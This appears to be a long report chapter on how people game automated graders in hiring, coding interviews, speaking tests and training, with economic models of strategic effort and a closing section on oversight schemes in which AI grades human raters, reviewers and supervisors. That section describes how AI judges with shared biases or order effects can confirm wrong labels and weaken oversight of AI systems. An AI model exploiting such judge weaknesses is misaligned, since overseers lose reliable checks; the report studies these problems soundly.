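Many employers also use autograders with hidden tests, but a job applicant usually can't keep resubmitting until the program passes. Having seen the question before helps more, and many of the questions are public.

### The stages of hiring

Hiring usually starts with software that compares résumés with the job description. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025), in *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines*, report that most of these systems look for keywords, and that some applicants add matching keywords in white text, which the software reads but a recruiter can't see. This is the same trick as the keyword strings on Edgenuity.

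Applicants who pass this stage often get a timed programming puzzle online. They then have interviews with the company's engineers, each lasting 45 minutes to an hour, where they solve more puzzles on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor and explain each step aloud. Some employers also use AI to conduct or score interviews.

Some automated hiring tests don't use AI for grading. According to Codility's *Inspect the methodology behind your assessment results*, the company runs coding tasks against test cases, a human interviewer scores live interviews against a rubric, and no AI model grades the response.

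### Practising from a public list

In one puzzle on LeetCode, a website where people prepare for coding interviews, users get a list of numbers and must find the unbroken run with the largest sum. Behroozi, Parnin and Barik note in *Hiring is Broken* that LeetCode users had reported getting this question at Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Uber, all within six months.

Take the list −2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4. The best run is 4, −1, 2, 1, which adds up to 6. The obvious method is to add up every possible run, but a list of n numbers has n(n + 1)/2 of them. That is 45 for this list and about five billion for a list of 100,000 numbers. A much faster method goes through the list once and works out the best sum that ends at each number:

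best sum ending here = the larger of x and (x + best sum ending at the previous number)

where x is the current number. For this list it gives −2, 1, −2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 1, 5, and the largest of these is the answer.

A coding interview question may require a method that is hard to invent in half an hour in front of a stranger, but easy to write down if you already know it. The test cases can't distinguish a candidate who invents the method from one who remembers it, because both submit the same few lines. Suppose a company draws two questions at random from 300 that circulate online, and a candidate has memorised the answers to 150. She has about a one in four chance of knowing both answers, and about a three in four chance of knowing at least one.

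Practice can also teach a more general skill. The method above is an example of dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones and works on many other puzzles. Someone who understands it can solve puzzles they haven't seen, and will notice sooner when a program is doing far too much work. So practising puzzles isn't necessarily gaming, though memorising particular answers is.

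Developers disagree about how much of this they need at work. In the Hacker News discussions that Behroozi and colleagues analysed, one developer said that dynamic programming almost never comes up in real applications, while another said they had used graph searches and a custom parser to solve business problems. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) examined 945 public practice questions and found that most tested knowledge with a plausible use in an ordinary software project. This doesn't show that the knowledge comes up often enough to justify months of practice.

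(Romaniuk also surveyed 911 people about how interviews have changed since 2005, but the results deserve little weight. Every respondent gave the same answer to all four questions about how far interviews in a given period differed from real work, which suggests a problem with the form or the data.)

Puzzles also leave out much of programmers' work, such as finding bugs in other people's code or writing code that colleagues can maintain for years, so a candidate who spends three months on puzzles isn't practising these skills. One Hacker News commenter worried that interviews reward solving the immediate problem quickly even if the code is an "unmaintainable mess". That would be unintended narrowing, but the comment is an opinion, and people who post about interviews online are probably unhappier with them than most.

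### Do the scores predict good work?

Ideally, an employer would test applicants, hire some without looking at the scores, and compare the hires' scores with the quality of their work a year later. Independent studies of this kind are hard to find for coding puzzles. Brown and Vaishampayan say hiring in the industry relies mainly on intuition. Codility says engineering leaders have validated its list of skills, but their approval can at most show that the list is sensible, not that high scorers do better work.

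The closest evidence is weak. *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi's 2022 dissertation, describes a study by Wyrich and colleagues of 32 software engineering students. Those who solved coding challenges had better exam grades and more programming experience. This suggests that the challenges measure something relevant, although exams are more like coding challenges than like a job.

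Google has reported that four interviews were enough to predict with 86 per cent confidence whether it should hire someone. Behroozi points out that this shows only how many interviews Google needs to reach a consistent decision, not whether the decision is right. An analysis of more than a thousand practice interviews on interviewing.io found that only about a fifth of candidates performed consistently from one interview to the next. The two findings are compatible because an average of four unreliable scores varies less than a single score.

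Employers who do compare scores with later performance face a statistical problem. They see the work only of the people they hired, who mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look smaller. Researchers correct for this with

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired and u is how many times more widely the scores vary among all applicants. If r is 0.2 and u is 2, the corrected figure is 0.38. If u is only 1.3, it is 0.26.

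So a test can look much better if its developers overestimate u. Romaniuk cites recent research that found earlier studies of hiring methods had systematically overcorrected in this way. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and scoring, still rank highly in the revised estimates. But those studies cover many occupations, so they don't show that a programming puzzle works.

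### Solving a problem while someone watches

Interview scores also depend on how well the candidate copes with an audience. Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues (2020), in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, randomly assigned computer science students to solve a puzzle on a whiteboard, either alone in a closed room or while thinking aloud in front of an experimenter. The students had 30 minutes to write a program that finds the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter. The researchers turned the whiteboard code into working programs and ran each on three test cases.

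In the private room, 14 of 22 students passed all three tests, compared with 10 of 26 who worked with someone watching. Excluding three students who ran out of time, the average score was 2.29 out of 3 in private and 1.58 when watched, a statistically significant difference. The watched students also reported more frustration and stress, and eye-tracking glasses recorded signs of greater mental effort.

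NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* quotes one of the researchers as saying that people in the traditional interview "performed half as well", which exaggerates the result. The median score fell from 3 to 1, but the average fell by less than a third. The gap in pass rates could easily be due to chance, since a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15.

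All four women in the private room passed, and none of the women in the watched group did. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are tiny. Two more women withdrew, and one of them seems to have been in the private room, where she misunderstood the question and had nobody to ask. If she had stayed and failed, four of the five women in the private group would have passed.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of having to talk, because only the watched students had to think aloud. In *Asynchronous Technical Interviews*, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) had 24 graduate students record themselves solving a puzzle and explaining it, with nobody else present. They explained themselves more clearly than 24 watched students from the first experiment, and their code was at least as good. But they had different puzzles, twice as long to solve them,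 and a computer instead of a whiteboard, so some of the improvement may not have come from removing the audience.

Even so, some good programmers probably fail these interviews because of nerves. A timed online puzzle has no audience, which is an advantage of automated grading, but a candidate who has practised only on a website may not be ready for the next stage. Romaniuk cites a survey of 131 people preparing for interviews, who rarely practised coding, explaining and being watched together.

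### How people present themselves to an AI

Candidates can also behave differently when they expect an AI rather than a person to judge them, even before they get any feedback. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, none involving coding. In most of the studies, participants described themselves for a job, a college place or a pool of research participants after being told that an AI (sometimes called an algorithm) or a human would assess them. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

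| Study | Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 freelancers | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| 1 | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Scale from 1 (analytical) to 7 (intuitive) | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
| 3, first stage | 1,138 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
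| 4 | 1,789 | Ranks given to analytical traits (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |
| 6 | 2,330 | As in study 4 | 18 | 20 | r = 0.15 |

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, and an r of 0.11 corresponds to a d of about 0.2. The effects are small to moderate, but they appeared with several kinds of measure. The pilot used a real advertisement for an event planner, although the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. In study 4, participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, knowing that their answers would decide whether they joined a research pool. So the effect doesn't depend on asking people to imagine an application.

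Study 3 included a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. They rated themselves 5.42 on average for being analytical, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Both kinds of assessment made people claim to be more analytical, but expecting an AI had more than twice the effect.

Participants in study 3 answered again at least four days later, some of them with a different assessor. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people scoring above 6, 27 per cent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. This probably overstates the effect on hiring. People's answers vary from week to week, so some would have crossed the cutoff even with the same assessor. And if an employer ranks candidates and takes the best ten, the AI would change who gets hired only to the extent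 that some people adjust their answers more than others.

Goergen and colleagues propose that people's beliefs about the grader explain the effect. In study 1, participants rated how much the assessor would prioritise analytical qualities, averaging 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Those who believed more strongly that the assessor would prioritise these qualities also described themselves as more analytical.

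Studies 5a and 5b tested the explanation by trying to change the belief. Some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. Others had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and presented themselves as slightly less analytical than the human-assessed group did. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation, because the writing task made many more people drop out of those groups.

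The belief may be false, because an AI grader can reward whatever its developers choose, including warmth or intuition. Participants knew nothing about the grader's criteria. Like the PTE candidates who talk like robots, an applicant for a nursing job who plays down her intuition could be answering less honestly and lowering her score.

The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a hiring company's game-based tests. Those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them said they had adapted their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) says the company's software doesn't use AI. Applicants who suspected an algorithm could still have been right, because software can score a game by fixed rules without AI.

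Involving a human in the assessment reduces the effect but does not remove it. In study 6, some participants learned that an AI would assess the first stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median rank total was 19, halfway between the medians of the AI and human groups.

The studies measured how people described themselves on one or two occasions, not whether they became more analytical. They don't show De Bellis's stronger claim, in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". Whether years of AI assessment would change how people think is still an open question.

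### Writing for an AI grader

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people produce different work when they expect an AI to grade it. In November 2024 they paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were, and told the others that a graduate student would. Captions in the top 30 per cent for each photograph earned a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions, regardless of which grader the worker had been told to expect. The AI grading cost $11.67, plus a day of programming, and the human grading cost $6,480, which helps to explain why employers are interested in AI grading.

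| | Expecting ChatGPT | Expecting a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Human grade, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers who expected an AI grader wrote longer captions, which got lower grades from both human and AI graders after an adjustment for length. Almog and colleagues conclude that these workers wrote more but worse. But the captions were longer partly because the workers expected an AI, and longer captions got higher grades, an advantage that the adjustment removes. The adjusted grades therefore show that the AI group's captions were worse than the other group's captions of the same length, not that they were worse overall. Without the adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the AI group's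 captions, apparently because more of them contained pasted text, which those graders rated highly.

Almog and colleagues suggest that the other workers kept their captions short because they expected a human to prefer concise writing. If so, people can misjudge human graders too, because an extra 100 characters raised the human grade by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. The workers never saw a grade during the task, so they couldn't correct their beliefs, and the experiment can't show what they would have learned from practice.

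### Outside help and new kinds of interview

The pasted text is a separate problem. A candidate who memorises 150 puzzles has at least learned the puzzles, but one who secretly gets the answer from a friend or an AI model may have learned nothing, and the score then measures the helper's ability. The caption experiment didn't forbid pasting, but workers were reluctant to admit to using AI. Only 13 of the 208 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT, while 29 predicted that detection software would flag their work when they could earn a dollar for a correct prediction.

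AI models can solve interview puzzles as easily as coursework, and some employers have responded by returning to in-person interviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person. Meeting in person makes it much harder for candidates to get secret help, but they can still recite memorised solutions, and they again face the stress of being watched.

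Other employers allow candidates to use AI. The design software company Canva announced in June 2025 that it expected candidates for many of its engineering jobs to use AI tools in interviews, and 404 Media reported the following month that Meta was trying out a coding interview with an AI assistant. Memorised puzzle solutions become nearly worthless in such interviews. Candidates instead have to direct the AI and notice when its code is wrong, which is closer to how many programmers work today. Romaniuk's 2026 proposal similarly uses short assessments based on tasks from the actual job and lets candidates use their normal tools. The proposal has not been tested, and employers will need to check whether people who do well in such interviews also do well at work, as they should have done with puzzle interviews.

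## Why some learners gain the skill and others only the score

Hiring has some of the strongest incentives to raise the score among the seven cases, but the evidence about how useful the score is is among the weakest. The table compares all seven. Clinical training has two rows because checklists and CPR devices gave such different results.

| Case | What the grader measures | Stakes | Attempts | Shared coaching | Strongest check | Result |
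|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulators | Distance from the ideal path, touchdown | Low in the simulator | From six landings to hours of practice | None reported | Performance in a real aircraft | Some transfer, signs of narrowing |
| Brain surgery simulator | Force, bleeding, instrument movement | None | Five or six operations | None reported | Untaught measures, blind ratings | Taught measures improved, but students slowed down |
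| Clinical checklists | Whether the student asks the listed questions | High | Few | Students guess the lists | Examiners' overall ratings | Knowing the list inflated scores |
| CPR devices | Depth, rate and release | Low | Short practice sessions | None reported | Retest without feedback, up to a year later | Real gain, which shrank |
| Essay engines | Length, vocabulary, errors | Low in class, high in exams | Often several drafts | Some, for exams | Human marks in a real exam | Small real gain in Brazil, though nonsense can score well |
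| PTE Academic | Speech and text, with more human marking since 2024 | Visas, university places | Paid retakes | Widespread | Same people's IELTS scores | Many templates, real gain unknown |
| Programming courses | Output on test inputs | Course marks | Often unlimited | Not studied | New questions without the grader | Students learned some of the grader's mistakes |
| Coding interviews | Mostly output on test inputs | A job | Few, after unlimited practice | Widespread | Students' exam grades | Effect on later work unknown |

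Learners can gain the skill even when the stakes are high. The Brazilian students were preparing for a university entrance exam and still improved. Candidates do share tricks most openly for PTE Academic and coding interviews, where a visa or a job depends on the score. But the checks are also weak in those two cases, so a real gain in skill would be hard to see.

One possible reason is that software scored only their practice. People marked the exam, so a trick that fooled the software would not have helped there. Similarly, student pilots get the grades that affect their careers from an instructor in a real aircraft. PTE candidates, by contrast, spent years preparing for software that produced almost their whole final score. These cases differ in too many ways to prove that this was the reason, but the pattern is what you would expect if learners put their effort into whatever improves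 the results that matter to them.

### Dividing limited effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A learner has a fixed amount of effort to divide between activities, such as studying and cheating. The grader can't observe the activities, only features of the work, such as a test mark. Each feature depends on the hours x that the learner spends on each activity:

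F = f(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)

Each a is how much an hour of that activity adds, and f is a curve that lets later hours count for less. The learner divides the hours to get the highest score, with no preference for honest work.

Suppose a speaking test measures content and fluency. An hour of practice adds 2 points of content and 1 of fluency, while an hour of memorising templates adds 4 points of fluency and no content. If the test gives content a weight of c and fluency a weight of v, an hour of practice is worth 2c + v and an hour of memorising is worth 4v. Practice pays better when

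2c + v > 4v, or c > 1.5v

With equal weights, ten hours of practice earn 30 points and ten hours of memorising earn 40, so the learner memorises for all ten. If content counts double, practice earns 50 and memorising still earns 40, so the learner practises for all ten. Real learners would switch more gradually, because the tenth hour of memorising probably adds less than the first.

The right weights also depend on the learner. If a weaker candidate gets only half as much out of an hour of practice (1 point of content and 0.5 of fluency), content needs more than 3.5 times the weight of fluency before practising raises the score more than memorising does. A test that gives content twice the weight of fluency would then lead the stronger candidate to practise and the weaker one to memorise. This fits with how Pearson's researchers describe templates, as a tool of low-skill candidates. Kleinberg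 and Raghavan cover one learner, or a group who all learn at the same rate, and leave mixed groups to later work.

### When changing the weights can't help

For some tests, no choice of feature weights will lead a learner who wants a high score to practise. This happens when other activities can raise every feature by at least as much as an hour of practice would, in less than an hour. The learner will then choose those activities and use the time saved to raise the score further. If no combination of other activities can do this, some set of weights makes practice the best choice.

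In the speaking example, memorising templates adds no content, so it can't replace practice at any price. Now suppose coaches start selling model answers, and an hour spent memorising those adds 5 points of content. The learner can replace the 2 points of content in 2/5 of an hour and the 1 point of fluency in 1/4 of an hour:

2/5 + 1/4 = 0.65 hours

No weighting of content and fluency will make practice the fastest way to raise the score here. If content counts for a lot, the learner memorises model answers, and if it doesn't, the learner memorises templates. But if model answers added only 2.5 points an hour, replacing an hour of practice would take 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 hours of memorising. Practice could then raise the score fastest, provided that content had between 1.5 and 2 times the weight of fluency. Raising the weight on content helps only up to a point, because above that range memorising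 model answers raises the score faster than practice does.

Practice is the better choice in that narrow range because it raises both features at once, even though it raises each one more slowly. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, an hour of studying adds 2 points each to a student's test and homework scores, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that score alone. Students gain more by cheating if the teacher grades only the test, but they gain more by studying if both scores count equally, because studying then adds 4 points in total. So it helps to measure several things that the skill improves together and that tricks improve only one at a time.

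Changing the weights on the features that PTE scores wouldn't do much to counter templates, because a template improves several of those features at once. The test needs to score a feature that a template can't supply, such as relevance to the question, which is roughly what Pearson's human raters now judge.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider every scoring rule under which improving a feature never lowers the score. They prove that if any such rule can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A test developer who can't find weights that work therefore has no reason to try a more complicated formula for combining the same features. Measuring something else or making cheating harder would be better.

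Finding the weights can still be difficult. The right weights depend on how much time learners have and how quickly their returns diminish, even though whether such weights exist does not. If a teacher wants learners to divide their time between two worthwhile activities, averaging two marking schemes that each achieve this can produce one that doesn't. The proof also assumes a score that can rise gradually. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open what happens when the result is a pass or a fail, as with a visa threshold.

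### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists had studied a similar problem in the workplace. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how to pay someone when some parts of the job are hard to measure. Their example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

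In the main version of the model, what work costs the employee depends only on the total effort. Extra work on one task therefore makes work on every other task more costly. A bonus for the measured task increases effort on that task and takes it away from the rest. The harder it is to measure the rest, the weaker the bonus should be, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus at all. (This relies on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which most employees do.)

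Practice that doesn't count towards a mark is the learner's equivalent of a fixed wage, so the model gives a reason to let pupils use essay software for feedback without recording the score. But removing the stakes doesn't prevent every problem. The students using the McGill surgical tutor had nothing to gain from their scores and still changed in ways nobody intended.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. If one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the employer can pay the first by results without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A learner has to acquire the whole skill, so a school can't divide it between two people, but it can divide the time. Pupils could work on grammar with software in one lesson and on argument with a teacher in another. Working for a higher grammar score then wouldn't reduce the time spent on argument,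 at least during lessons.

### Scoring rules built to resist manipulation

Developers can also try to predict how people will manipulate a scoring rule and design the rule to allow for it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this in Kenya with a phone app like those lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone habits. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

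The researchers first paid people to change single habits, such as how many texts they sent, to find out how hard each one was to change. In their model, a person responds to a rule by changing a habit by

β / c

where β is what the rule pays for each call or text, and c measures how quickly the cost of changing the habit rises. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives the figures for income. The standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, with c at 0.035, and paid about 0.6 cents for each call made, with c at 0.59. The model therefore predicts about 11 fewer texts a week but only one extra call. The manipulation-resistant rule cut the deduction for texts to about 0.1 cents and left the payment for calls almost unchanged.

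Some participants saw only the reward on offer. Others were shown the rule in everyday language, with sliders that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts, according to the study's 2026 online appendix. Disclosing the standard rule made its predictions 23 per cent worse, while disclosing the resistant rule made its predictions 9.3 per cent worse, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The smaller loss is a useful improvement, but it comes from only a few hundred weekly results, and participants had little time to discover and share better tricks.

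The resistant rule was still a poor measure of income. Even before anyone had a reason to manipulate their phone habits, these habits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. The researchers also estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so some of the differences in scores would reflect skill at gaming.

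A test developer would need to know how hard each feature is to fake, and experiments like this are expensive. The appendix describes a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to a payment. Their answers overstated the difficulty of changing the number of texts by a factor of about a hundred. Even so, the researchers predict that a rule for guessing income based on these answers would get about four fifths of the benefit, apparently because the answers still ranked the habits usefully. They predict no benefit from using the answers in a rule that guessed intelligence.

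A more basic problem with using the method to train people is that it assumes changing a habit doesn't change what the rule is meant to measure. Sending fewer texts, for example, doesn't make anyone richer. But teaching is supposed to change the skill being measured. A rule that gave little weight to everything people can easily alter would also discourage them from learning whatever is easy to learn. A training grader needs features that are hard to fake but respond to honest practice, such as compression depth rather than word length.

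### Learners who don't know the rule

All these models assume that people know how the score works and respond to it optimally. In the speaking example, suppose content counts twice as much as fluency but a candidate believes it counts only 1.2 times as much. She will memorise templates, although practice would get her a higher score. The opposite mistake can help, because if the weights are equal and she believes content counts double, she will practise.

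Telling people the weights doesn't fully solve this. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that people given information about the weights tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important. The errors grew when there were more features or the weights were less equal. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest, perhaps to fix their weakest point. Working on a weak point is often good for learning, but it may not be the fastest way to raise a score.

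Such mistakes can hurt whoever relies on the score. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that qualified people may do too little to pass while unqualified people do more than they need to, in which case an employer would have been better off if applicants had known exactly how to game the test. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to pass-or-fail decisions in which people don't fully know the rule or how their actions affect the measurements, which is closer to most job applicants' situation.

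Job applicants often know only that an AI will assess them. Goergen and colleagues note that laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require organisations to be open about using AI in assessments. If an employer discloses the AI but not what it rewards, applicants have to guess. In these experiments, they guessed that it preferred analytical people, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

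The Kenyan experiment gives a weaker hint of the same problem. Participants who wanted to look like high earners but hadn't seen the rule made about seven fewer calls a week and sent about 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Participants who saw the rule changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance.

Even when people guess this badly, secrecy may not protect a test for long. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that people learn about a secret rule from its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders in the meantime. PTE candidates who pay for coaching may be such insiders, although some of the advice they buy is probably wrong.

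### Learners who aren't trying to game anything

A pupil who follows her essay software's advice on commas is trusting it to tell her what needs work, not calculating which hour of work earns the most marks. The effort model could be extended to cover her by treating each piece of feedback as a reward for attention, and it would correctly predict that she neglects her argument. But the remedy it implies, giving argument more weight in the final score, won't help her if the feedback never mentions argument.

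The model also can't represent what happened to the McGill surgical students, because Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that no activity ever makes a feature worse. Learning to move the forceps gently seems to have slowed the students' other hand, a side effect of practice that would have occurred however they divided their time.

The model also leaves out learning over time. Apart from diminishing returns, an hour of practice adds the same amount whether or not the learner has practised before. But someone who understands dynamic programming will learn more from the next ten puzzles than someone who has memorised ten answers. Practice may therefore be the better choice over a year even if memorising is better this week, though a learner with a test on Friday has good reason to ignore the long-term benefit. The model also omits the guidance hypothesis, that learners come to rely on feedback,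 because this too concerns the lasting effects of practice.

### Are human graders just as easy to game?

People wrote for examiners long before scoring software existed, so machines may not have made anything worse. Human graders have similar weaknesses. They often miss unfamiliar templates, and in the caption experiment they rewarded extra length more than ChatGPT did. Humans can also want a particular result. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on New York's high school exit exams, where teachers nudged pupils' scores over the pass mark.

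Human graders are harder to game than checklists and older essay-scoring engines. When Singla and colleagues altered school essays, humans were much better than the engines at noticing that the text made no sense. In the experiment with leaked clinical exams, detailed leaks inflated the score on the checklist, which works like a simple automated grader, but hardly changed the examiners' overall rating of the same performances. Humans may be just as easy to game as the best current language models, which are much harder to fool with the tricks that worked on older engines.

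Gaming depends on how easily learners can find a trick as well as how often the trick works. Software can return a score in seconds, as often as the learner likes, and it usually treats everyone's work the same way, so a trick that one student discovers can work for thousands of others. Human examiners are slower and less consistent, and a phrase that impresses one may irritate the next. That inconsistency is a flaw in grading, but it also makes coaching less reliable. Software could therefore attract more gaming than human examiners even if it were no easier to fool on any single essay.

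The Brazilian trial came closest to comparing human and automated graders for practice, and adding human graders made little difference. But the students knew that people would mark the exam. No study seems to have randomly assigned learners to prepare for either a human or an automated grader, made that grader's score count, and then tested both groups on the real task.

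## Oversight schemes in which AI evaluates human work

People do much of the checking of AI systems. They rate a model's answers during training, review safety research, and look over a model's work before anyone relies on it. An oversight scheme is any arrangement like these for finding out whether AI systems, or the work they depend on, can be trusted. AI has begun to grade the people in such schemes. A supervisor who learns the grader's quirks may let through mistakes that affect everyone who uses the AI they check, whereas a student who learns an automated essay grader's quirks mostly harms her own writing.

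### Checking the people who rate and label data

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which workers rank several of a model's possible answers and the developer combines the rankings if more than one person ranked the same answer. Training then pushes the model towards what the workers preferred. If the workers all like long answers, the model will learn to write long answers.

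The firms that supply these workers publish little about how they check them. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI training, offers an automatic authenticity check for signs that a participant used an AI tool to write a free-text answer. Most of the published detail comes from research systems. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system in which language models label the data and flag the labels most likely to be wrong, and people review only those. On most benchmarks, models trained on this data performed within 2 per cent of models trained on fully human-labelled data, and the method cut human labelling costs by up to 90 per cent. The system checks a model's labels, but a company could use a similar model to check its human workers.

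*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person or a model can supply the original label, and either can check it. After each check, the system can accept the label, request another check, get a new label or send the case for a final decision. In the paper's example, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers although it is worse. A judge that also favors long answers then approves the label, and so does the next judge. A system that treats the two approvals as independent evidence becomes more confident in the wrong label.

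Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose 70 per cent of labels are right initially, and a judge passes 90 per cent of right labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Each pass triples the odds that the label is right, so the system's confidence rises to 95 per cent after two passes and 99.999 per cent after ten. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the judges share a bias that makes them pass this label whether or not it is right. Two passes should then raise confidence only to 79 per cent, and ten should leave it at 76 per cent. Each pass after the third should lower confidence slightly, because a long unbroken run of passes is evidence of the bias.

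Yang and colleagues prove that a system that ignores shared bias can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that, under some conditions, getting a fresh label instead of another opinion on the existing one can settle whether the label is correct. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking bias and correctness together cut expected loss by a modest 4.65 per cent on average compared with tracking them separately.

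### Reviewing research

Two large AI conferences have tried using AI in peer review. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague, mistaken or unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments. About 27 per cent of those who got comments revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average, and researchers who judged the reviews blind found the revised ones more informative. As with school essays, a better revised draft doesn't show whether the reviewers would write a better review next time without help.

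For its 2026 conference, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, added an AI-written review to the human reviews in the first round. The AI review gave no score and no recommendation on acceptance. Authors therefore have little reason to write for the AI unless they think its review influences the people who decide. That could change quickly if a conference counted the AI review toward its decisions.

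### Choosing and training supervisors

AI also helps select the people who supervise AI. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts such as doctors and lawyers, screens applicants through interviews conducted by AI. Many of the people it places then write or grade material for training models. Its competitor micro1 uses an AI interviewer in much the same way. If these applicants behave like the people who presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI assessor, the pool of raters may lean towards people who are good at sounding analytical, but nobody seems to have tested this.

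There seems to be no published example of a developer using AI to train and then certify human supervisors. The ICLR experiment comes closest, since it gave automated feedback to people whose job is to find faults in research. But the technology for a full programme already exists. A trainee could review a hundred pieces of AI-written code, get a mark from a language model after each, and qualify once their average was high enough. This would be cheap, and experience with autograders suggests many trainees would like the immediate feedback.

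### How well AI judges safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

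The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion matched this preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 models had each tossed a coin for every pair, the luckiest would have been expected to score

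50 + 1.84 × 5.2 ≈ 60 per cent

where 5.2 is the standard error in percentage points and 1.84 is how many standard errors the highest of 19 such scores lies above the average. So the 60 per cent could be luck. It probably isn't entirely luck, because Fable 5 rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it scored the proposals one at a time. But newer models did no better. Opus 5, one of the most recent in the test, scored near chance.

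Baig and colleagues found two main causes of the models' errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the question drove the model's stated reasons 42 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

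An order effect in the grader's judgments is mostly noise to a human trainee who can't choose the order, so it wastes practice without teaching much. But a consistent preference for proposals that stick closely to the question would teach trainees to write such proposals, whether or not they were the best research.

When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier human judgments, the models learned the grader, as people do. They often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

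*TASTE* is a limited guide to AI reviewers. A model wrote all the proposals, so the test provides little direct evidence of how AI judges human research. The test also has no answer key, only the opinions of other researchers, and nobody carried out the research to see which opinion was right. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered view. The published timetable supports the ten-minute figure.

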